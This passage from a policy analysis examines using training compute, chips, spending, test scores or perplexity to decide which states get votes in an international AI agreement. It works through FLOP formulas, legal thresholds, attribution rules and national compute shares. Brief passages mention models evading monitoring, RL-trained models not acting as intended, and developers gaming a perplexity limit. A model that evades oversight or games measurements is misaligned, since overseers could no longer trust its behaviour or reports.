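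There is also the practical objection that outsiders who regard an agreement as unfair can refuse to join it, and some of them may be capable states in ten years. Hatz reports the view that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Hatz also warns that relying on a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequalities.

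### When states restrict membership

Whether a small group is better than a large one depends on the problem that the agreement has to solve. Koremenos and colleagues offer three conjectures about membership:

| Problem | Expected membership as the problem gets worse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement: members are tempted to cheat | More restrictive | A smaller group can reserve the benefits for members who contribute |
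| Uncertainty about preferences: states do not know who intends to cooperate | More restrictive | Demanding conditions put off states that do not share the group's aims |
| Distribution: states disagree about how to share the gains | More inclusive | More members allow more trade-offs |

These are informal generalisations about how states pursue their interests, and the theory does not imply that the resulting institutions are fair. An AI agreement would probably face all three problems at once. Governments would be tempted to exceed the training limit, they would distrust one another's intentions, and they would disagree about who should get the economic gains. In that case the conjectures conflict, and Koremenos and colleagues do not provide weights for combining them.

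The enforcement conjecture also depends on whether members can keep the benefits to themselves. An alliance can refuse to defend a country that has not joined, but nobody can reserve a repaired ozone layer for the states that gave up ozone-depleting gases. AI agreements could offer both kinds of benefit. Members could deny outsiders chips or access to models, but outsiders would still benefit if the members avoided a global disaster. A club that supplied chips could therefore restrict its membership more effectively than one that mainly provided safety.

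None of the conjectures supports selecting members by capability in particular. If the worry is cheating, the group needs states that will contribute and keep the rules. A large stock of chips does not make a state more likely to comply, though it does make its compliance more important.

### Can a threshold reveal intentions?

Entry conditions can sometimes help governments tell which states to trust. Kydd's *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2001) applies this idea to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Candidates had to meet standards so demanding that only a state that really meant to cooperate would be willing to meet them. Koremenos and colleagues add that membership conveys no information when joining is too easy.

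A high price is not enough, though. The test has to be more costly for the states that the group wants to keep out. Let V be the value of a seat, the same for every state, and let c_T and c_U be the net cost of passing the test for a trustworthy and an untrustworthy state. The test separates the two if

c_T < V < c_U

Then only the trustworthy state finds the seat worth its cost. If the untrustworthy state values the seat more, perhaps because it wants to use its vote to weaken inspections, the difference between the two states' costs must be even larger.

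Suppose two states, A and B, each value a seat at 10. A intends to keep the rules. B has a secret AI weapons project that it values at 7. The agreement would ban the project, but B can continue it by staying out.

To pass a compute test, each state has to build a computing cluster for 12, which will bring in 5 from commercial customers. A's net cost is 7. B can also use the cluster to improve its secret project, which is worth another 3, so its net cost is 4. Both states build the cluster and take their seats, and the other members learn nothing about which of the two to trust.

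Raising the threshold makes things worse. If the required cluster costs 16 and brings the same benefits, A's net cost is 11 and B's is 8, so A drops out and B joins.

If members of the original cluster must accept inspections, each state bears a cost of 1 in staff time and disruption. We assume for now that the inspectors would certainly find B's project, so B would have to give it up. A's net cost rises to 8. B's net cost is now 15, which is 12 for the cluster, less 5 from customers, plus 1 for inspections and 7 for the lost project.

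| Test | Net cost to A | Net cost to B | Who takes a seat worth 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 7 | 4 | Both |
| More compute | 11 | 8 | Only B |
| Compute and inspections | 8 | 15 | Only A |

Inspections can deter B from joining and hiding its project even if they sometimes miss it. Compared with staying out, B is 5 better off if it gets away with hiding the project and 15 worse off if inspectors catch it, because it then loses both the seat and the project. If the chance of being caught is q, B's expected gain is 5 − 20q, which is negative when q is above one in four. If q is lower than that, B does better on average by joining and secretly keeping its project than by staying out.

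The compute test adds nothing useful here. If the agreement dropped it and kept reliable inspections, joining would require A to sacrifice only 1 and B 8. Both would take the seat, and B would give up its weapons project and come under the rules. With these numbers, the combined test correctly identifies B as untrustworthy but leaves it outside the agreement with its project. If B valued the project at more than 9, it would stay out either way.

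NATO faced a version of this problem, because its conditions of entry could build trust with new members while damaging it with Russia, which remained outside. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020), in *Evaluating NATO Enlargement*, recall that critics warned enlargement would antagonise Russia, while supporters expected it to stabilise Europe and spread democracy. The two sides were still having much the same argument several rounds of expansion later. NATO could defend its members without Russia's cooperation, but an agreement to prevent dangerous AI would need every state able to build it to comply, including those a good screening test would turn away.

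## Training compute as the test: measuring it and assigning it to a state

If an AI agreement gave votes to states with enough training compute, someone would have to count the operations in each training run and do the harder job of deciding which state gets credit for them.

### Two ways to count the operations

One method starts from the model. A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its *parameters* are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives

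C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and utilisation is 40 per cent, the total is about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The same chips could train the 400-billion-parameter model in less than eleven days.

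To use the model-based formula, a certifier needs N and D, which companies seldom publish for their best models. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should then count only those in use. For example, if a model uses 100 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the correct figure is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A certifier who used the full trillion would get ten times as much.

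For the hardware formula, inspectors could count the chips, but they would need the company's records to know how long the chips spent training one model rather than serving customers or running experiments. Many chips also work about twice as fast when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, so the same chips could perform about twice as many operations in the same 90 days.

Outside estimates of training compute can be far too high or too low. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that some of the Claude Opus models, made by the American developer Anthropic, took 3 × 10^26 operations in the 8-bit format to train, or about 50,000 chips' worth. When Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26, Nesov cut the guess to about 25,000 chips. To reach the new figure, Nesov changed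 the assumed number format, utilisation and amount of training data per parameter, and nothing public shows which of the old assumptions was wrong. A government estimating a rival's compute from outside would have the same difficulty.

### Thresholds in law

Legislators already use training compute to decide which developers need closer supervision.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties for developers above it | Status in late 2026 |
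|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's | Enacted |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Report training runs and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

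Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU threshold is only a presumption. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it does not pose "systemic risk" under the Act, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the line. The cumulative count includes compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers use either formula, as long as they think the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

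California also considers company size, applying its heaviest duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how the law relies on these companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The state may go further, as *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards in November 2026.

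All of these thresholds impose duties on developers, and none gives a state any rights, which makes them weak precedents for a voting rule. Crossing 10^26 brings a company only more supervision. If it also won the company's government a vote, the government would want the run to count and might pay to make it larger. Extra operations are easy to add, because a developer can pass the same text through a model repeatedly, which raises D in the formula while the model learns less each time. A regulator enforcing a duty has to check for understated counts, and a certifier assigning votes would also have to check for runs padded in this way.

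A supervision threshold can also be rough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes it as an "initial filter" for models that may be risky. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, and closer tests can then show that the model is harmless. When a threshold determines who can vote, no later stage corrects the mistake. Under the EU's 30 per cent margin, a reported 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, a range that spans the threshold. A regulator can accept that uncertainty, but a government that had just lost its vote probably would not.

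Supervision and voting rights can also call for moving the threshold in opposite directions. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for supervising large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, so that the rules cover more models. If an agreement used the same threshold to assign votes, a technical decision to supervise more models could also add new voters, and existing voters would have a reason to resist it.

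### Whose training run is it?

Governments that impose duties on AI developers don't have to settle which state owns a training run, because several of them can supervise the same one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants each government to be sure about models trained on its territory and models from companies headquartered there. At the time, American companies also had to report large computing jobs that foreign customers ran in their data centres. The EU applies its AI Act to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. If votes depended on training runs, this overlap would let several states qualify on the same run.

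An agreement could credit a training run to the state of the developer's headquarters, the data centre, the chip owner or the funder. Suppose an agreement gives a vote to any state with a run above 10^26 FLOP. An American company trains a model with 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, using chips rented from a Dutch cloud company. A Saudi fund supplies 50 per cent of the money, a Japanese investor 30 per cent and American shareholders 20 per cent.

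| Attribution rule | Credit for the run | States that gain a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's headquarters | United States, 3.1 × 10^26 | United States |
| Location of the data centre | United Arab Emirates, 3.1 × 10^26 | United Arab Emirates |
| Owner of the chips | Netherlands, 3.1 × 10^26 | Netherlands |
| Funder, in proportion | Saudi Arabia 1.55 × 10^26, Japan 0.93 × 10^26, United States 0.62 × 10^26 | Saudi Arabia |

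One training run can thus give a vote to any of four countries, and the only thing that changes is the attribution rule.

The case for assigning the training run to the state where the company has its headquarters is that the American company has the staff and methods to repeat the run elsewhere, and its home government can order it to stop. But a company can move its headquarters, or train through a foreign subsidiary, much more easily than a country can build an AI industry.

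A data centre cannot move, and it is hard to hide, so location is probably the easiest of the four facts to check. The Emirati government could also shut the centre down, but it might not be able to train such a model itself. If the American company left, the Emirates would still have the building, but perhaps nobody who knew how to do the training.

The Dutch cloud company could cancel the rental, which gives the Dutch government some influence through company law. But chip ownership is easier to rearrange than location, since a company can put its chips in the name of a subsidiary in almost any country. Funding seems the worst of the four. Investors usually fund a company rather than a particular run, and they have little power to stop the training once the company has spent the money.

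The better rule depends on the purpose of the vote. Headquarters is the closest fit if the vote is meant to include the states that could build a dangerous model, while location is better if it is meant to include those that could enforce a limit. The Netherlands in this example has a weaker claim for either purpose.

Drafters might try to avoid the choice by dividing the credit. If they split the run equally among the four states that each gained a vote in the table, each state would get about 0.78 × 10^26 FLOP and none would pass, although the run was three times the threshold. If each of the four got full credit, a single run would create four votes.

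Some cases are unclear under every rule. A company can spread a run over data centres in several countries, and the location rule would then need a way to divide it. A developer can also start from another developer's published model. The EU guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. Suppose a company in another country takes the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the first example and trains it with a further 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just over a third of the original. A cumulative count would attribute 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP to the company's home state, nearly four times what the company used. The agreement could avoid this by counting only the added compute.

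### What the count misses

Belfield gives the main reason for using compute, which is that a developer knows roughly how much a training run will take before it starts. Regulating by capability would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it. Scholefield and colleagues add that compute depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so it can be detected, counted and withheld.

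The argument assumes that compute is a fair guide to capability. Belfield (2024) stated this assumption explicitly and warned that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. A few months later, Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws relied on the assumption that larger training runs were the path to better models, while companies were already turning to other methods.

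Reinforcement learning is one of these. Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call *pretraining*. In *reinforcement learning*, the model then practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and the developer's software rewards good results. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include this stage. California's law includes it, but even a count of every operation would not measure capability reliably, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning can add more capability than one spent on pretraining. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 did about equally well in pretraining, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

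*Inference* is the computation that a trained model uses to answer questions. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^11 for the 400-billion-parameter model. In principle, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could produce 50 million tokens a second at the same utilisation. A government could use that capacity to run many copies of the model, or to let each copy reason for longer before it answers, which often improves the result. A state with a good model and many chips may therefore be able to do more than a state with a slightly better model and few chips, a difference that training compute does not measure.

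In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. A compute test would therefore understate the capability of a state whose companies distil foreign models. New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

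Better algorithms undermine the measure most, because they weaken the link between operations and capability for everyone. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. Developers normally keep these figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would put Anthropic at some disadvantage against its competitors. He attributed many of the recent gains to algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

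This is a problem for a rule that gives a state a vote for a training run above 10^26 FLOP. A country whose only frontier developer was Anthropic could have had some of the best models in the world and still depended on one or two unusually large ones for its vote. A less efficient developer could pass the threshold easily with a worse model. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

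Compute still matters, as McCandlish also said. Nesov guesses that the methods Anthropic introduced in 2026 have the same effect as using about three times as much compute, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would now match an older one of 3 × 10^26. That would shift the threshold a long way, but a state with only a few hundred chips still could not train a frontier model. A compute threshold could probably still separate states with a large AI industry from states with none. It is much less reliable for states near the threshold, where the disputes would be.

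### Chips, spending and test scores

An agreement could count the chips in a country instead of the operations in a training run. The repealed American order had a threshold of this kind for computing clusters, set at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, equal to the capacity of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. *Installed compute* covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, and inspectors can measure it without looking inside a training run.

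However, installed compute includes chips that are idle or used for weather forecasting. A state that hosted foreign companies' data centres would rank high without having a developer of its own, and the drafters would still have to decide whether to assign chips by location or by owner. Installed compute is therefore a better measure of a state's potential to train AI than of the training it has done. For an agreement that works by controlling chips, potential may be the right measure.

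A spending test has a precedent in the $30 million test for seabed pioneers, and companies already keep accounts. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But part of such a bill goes on serving customers rather than training models. Prices also differ between countries, so a company that had to pay more for chips because of export controls would seem more capable. A spending test favours inefficient developers for the same reason a compute test does.

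Scores on capability tests come closest to what the parties to an agreement would care about. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (Effective Altruism Forum) compares the index to IQ because the size of each step depends on the modelling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

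How much this matters depends on the kind of threshold. A certifier only needs to rank the models to give votes to the states with the five best. To give votes to every state with a model at least 80 per cent as good as the leader's, it would need a scale on which ratios between scores are meaningful, which they are not on a scale like IQ. Developers could also train their models for the tests that decide who gets a vote. A model has to be submitted for testing to get a score, so a state could not use its best model to qualify while keeping it secret.

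### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the leading American developers began to argue publicly about another measure. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of

−ln p

over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0.

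On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (another name for loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70.

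On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. They proposed that developers limit how capable AI may become relative to people and prove their safeguards are adequate before each further step. They backed perplexity as the shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

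Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute: it reflects better algorithms. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than the 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

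Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these drawbacks.

First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks a developer could make its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. Finally, if a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning,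 which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't act as people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate how a developer could game the limit with the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, which makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also worry that developers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, and could then advance very quickly if someone relaxed or broke it. They still support the proposal because it would gain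 time and others could add to it later.

Pachocki had already conceded that it is difficult to compare perplexity between companies. One reason is that they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose model A splits a text into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, and model B splits the same text into 1,700 tokens with an average loss of 0.55. B has the lower loss per token, but its total loss is 935 and A's is 910, so A predicted the text slightly better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would put Anthropic's models closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for, and the example suggests they are right, because the certifier can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

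All of this concerns a limit on developers. Nobody in the debate proposed perplexity as a qualification for votes, and some of the objections would change if it were used that way. A state that wanted a vote would have no use for the missing Z, because it would want its developers' perplexity to look as low as possible. The developers could lower it by training on the certifier's test text, so the text would have to stay secret. Somebody would also have to choose the text. OpenAI measured its models on its own code. A test on English prose would favour different developers from a test on Chinese prose or on software, and governments would argue about the choice much as they argued about railways and merchant ships at the ILO.

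Ranking states by perplexity is open to the same objection about reinforcement learning, because it would place a state whose best model was GPT-4.5 above one whose best model was o3.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica likewise wants more attention to the share of development work that AI does and to how well people can monitor it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports AI's share of the company's research, the oversight of its AI agents and its allocation of compute. These measures may be better guides to danger than any count of operations, but they come from inside the company. A state that wanted to use them to claim a vote would first have to persuade its developers to let foreign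 inspectors in.

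## Which states would pass a compute threshold

Public estimates put only American models above 10^26 FLOP. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, China, France and Saudi Arabia would also qualify, although Saudi Arabia has only one model above that level, and it exceeds it by only about 10 per cent.

### The list by headquarters

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, searched developers' releases, test leaderboards and popular downloads for very large models. By about mid-2025 it had found 33 trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch names the developers, so the bottom two rows of the table assign each developer to the country where it is headquartered. The examples in the top two rows are based on the 6 × N × D formula and developers' published figures.

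| Threshold | States with a developer above it, mid-2025 | Models that matter most for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | The six states below, Israel and others | Jurassic-1 (Israel), 3.2 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 FLOP | The four states below, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and probably others | EXAONE 3.5 (South Korea), 1.2 × 10^24; Falcon 180B (Emirates), 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | United States (26 models), China (4), France (2), Saudi Arabia (1) | Mistral Large 2 (France), 2.1 × 10^25; Aramco Metabrain (Saudi Arabia), 1.1 × 10^25 |
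| 10^26 FLOP | United States (1 or 2 models) | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26; Claude Opus 4, about 1.5 × 10^26 |

Most of Epoch's figures are estimates, and for some models Epoch worked backwards from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put France's best model just below 10^25. Epoch also calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true number could be as low as 5 × 10^25, so Grok-3 may have been the only model above 10^26. Epoch could not tell whether another 22 models belong on the 10^25 list.

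The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, would exclude hardly any state that wanted to pass it, because almost any government could afford a training run of that size. Such a run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*.

Assigning models to states by the developer's headquarters can still be disputed. Six of the 26 models counted as American come from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. If the subsidiary's headquarters counted instead of the parent's, Britain would pass the 10^25 threshold and the American total would fall to 20.

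Public datasets also differ in how they count models developed in more than one country. Our World in Data counts a model once for every country where one of its authors' institutions is based. Poleg, who charts Epoch's data on the website *Old/New*, divides a model's compute equally among the countries involved. On that basis, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in 2026.

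### The list by location

Counting training runs by data-centre location could change the list a good deal, but developers rarely say where they trained a model. For example, a research institute in Abu Dhabi developed Falcon 180B using chips rented from Amazon's cloud. Under a location rule, the run would count for the Emirates only if those chips were located there.

The same split appears across the industry that supplies AI. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps 137 positions that countries can occupy, from raw materials to finished models. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of them, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam holds one position through its own companies and four through activity on its territory.

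The locations of past training runs are mostly unknown, so the next best evidence is which data centres could carry out a large one. Epoch measures their capacity in *H100-equivalents*. One H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10^15 operations per second.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 36 days. China therefore has at least one site that could meet the highest threshold in the table, if Huawei's chips can reach that utilisation when working together. A Chinese developer may already have passed 10^26 FLOP since Epoch compiled its list.

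Germany would gain more from a location rule. It has no developer on Epoch's list, but it has Jupiter, a public supercomputer with 24,000 chips. If each chip is about as fast as an H100, Jupiter could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 12 days and one of 10^26 in four months. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) also describes the European Union's plans for five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Up to five European states could then host runs above 10^26, even if none of them had a company that knew how to train a frontier model.

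### Shares of the world's compute

An agreement could also set its threshold as a share of all AI compute. In their blueprint for mid-sized economies to build frontier models together, Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at 5 per cent. They put US compute at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, China's at 231,000 and the other G7 countries' combined total at 79,000.

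Those absolute numbers are far too low, because they come from Epoch's data on known supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total performance in March 2025, but considers the split between countries broadly right. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures in particular as lower bounds because so little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

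Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI* uses a different method, based mainly on customs records for imported chips. It reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's earlier figure of 15 per cent came from a different method, so the drop to 10 per cent does not show that it lost ground.

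China would be almost exactly at a threshold of a tenth of world compute. Whether it passed could then depend on the certifier's choice of unit, because China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, as many of its chips are slower models. The rule would also have to cover smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's total. China would have to declare these chips to the certifier for them to count.

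Counting compute by owner gives yet another result. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of their chips are in other countries and would count toward those countries' totals under a location rule.

A threshold set as a share of the leader's compute is easier to meet than one set at the same share of the world's. According to the customs figures, China has about 14 per cent of the American total, so it would pass a threshold of a tenth. In the blueprint, the EU has 5 per cent of the world's compute and the United States has 75 per cent, so the EU would fail even if its members counted as one. China's margin may shrink. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could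 be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

### Why a fixed threshold decays

As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to get the same result. If methods become r times as efficient each year, then after t years a developer can match a run of C FLOP with

C / r^t

If training efficiency triples every year, matching the result of a 10^26 FLOP run takes 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then exclude a state that could do everything the first voting states could do when they qualified.

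The rate at which efficiency improves is uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *Compute & Hardware*, an online compilation of AI statistics, gives a doubling time of eight months (about a 2.8-fold increase per year), with a range of five to fourteen months. The two ends of that range lead to very different thresholds.

| Time for efficiency to double | Gain per year | Compute needed to match a 10^26 run after three years |
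|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

Efficiency may now be improving faster than the middle row suggests. In a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had started falling seven times as fast as before. If every doubling of compute lowered loss by the same amount, OpenAI would have needed seven times as many doublings a year to achieve this through compute alone. The analysis does not yield a new value of r, because better methods and larger runs both lower loss, and OpenAI is only one company.

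Drafters could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but they would have to agree on r first. After three years, someone who accepted the top row of the table would set a threshold 25 times as high as someone who accepted the bottom row.

Growth in hardware, by contrast, lets more states pass the original threshold. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A state whose largest training run used 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 in just under two years if its runs grew at that rate. The pace may be slowing, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

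A list of qualifying states could be out of date within a year of the certifier drawing it up, because data centres can be built quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites one frontier data centre that took around four months to build and a planned gigawatt-scale site that should take twelve.

### A threshold that moves with the leader

A relative threshold avoids part of this problem. Epoch AI uses both absolute and relative thresholds in its data. It calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and "frontier" if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out.

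Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each kind of threshold. They projected that total AI compute would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train models for release, falling to 30 per cent from 2027. They then divided that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

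| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals, so they could only rise. But Kumar and Manning also expected the number of new models above each fixed threshold to grow every year. They expected the number near the leader to stay about the same, which is an advantage for a regulator with a fixed staff.

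The forecast for 10^25 has held up reasonably well. Epoch had counted 33 models by mid-2025, already enough to reach the bottom of the range forecast for the end of that year. The forecast for 10^26 looks less secure. It assumes that developers will keep using extra compute for larger runs, but McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26. If other leading developers did the same, the total for 2026 could fall well short of 24.

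These numbers are counts of models, not states. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, 26 belong to one country, so a fivefold increase in models might add only a few voting states. A relative threshold can also suddenly reduce the number of states that qualify, even if the number of models near the leader stays steady.

At the end of 2024, the largest training run was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia would all have passed a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run, and the Emirates would have been roughly at the threshold with Falcon 180B. In February 2025 the American company xAI released Grok-3, trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25. China's largest model on Epoch's list, GLM-4-Plus, fell short at 3.6 × 10^25. One company's training run would have reduced the group from at least four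 states to the United States alone.

A threshold at a hundredth of the largest run would have kept all four, and the Emirates would have narrowly missed it. Drafters could also use the average of the five largest runs, or phase in each change over a few years, to reduce the effect of any one unusual model.

But a relative threshold measured in FLOP doesn't account for efficiency, so one company's very large run could exclude a developer that trains better models with less compute. If the largest runs stop growing, the threshold stops rising too and becomes less effective over time, as a fixed threshold does.

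### Months behind on a seventh of the compute

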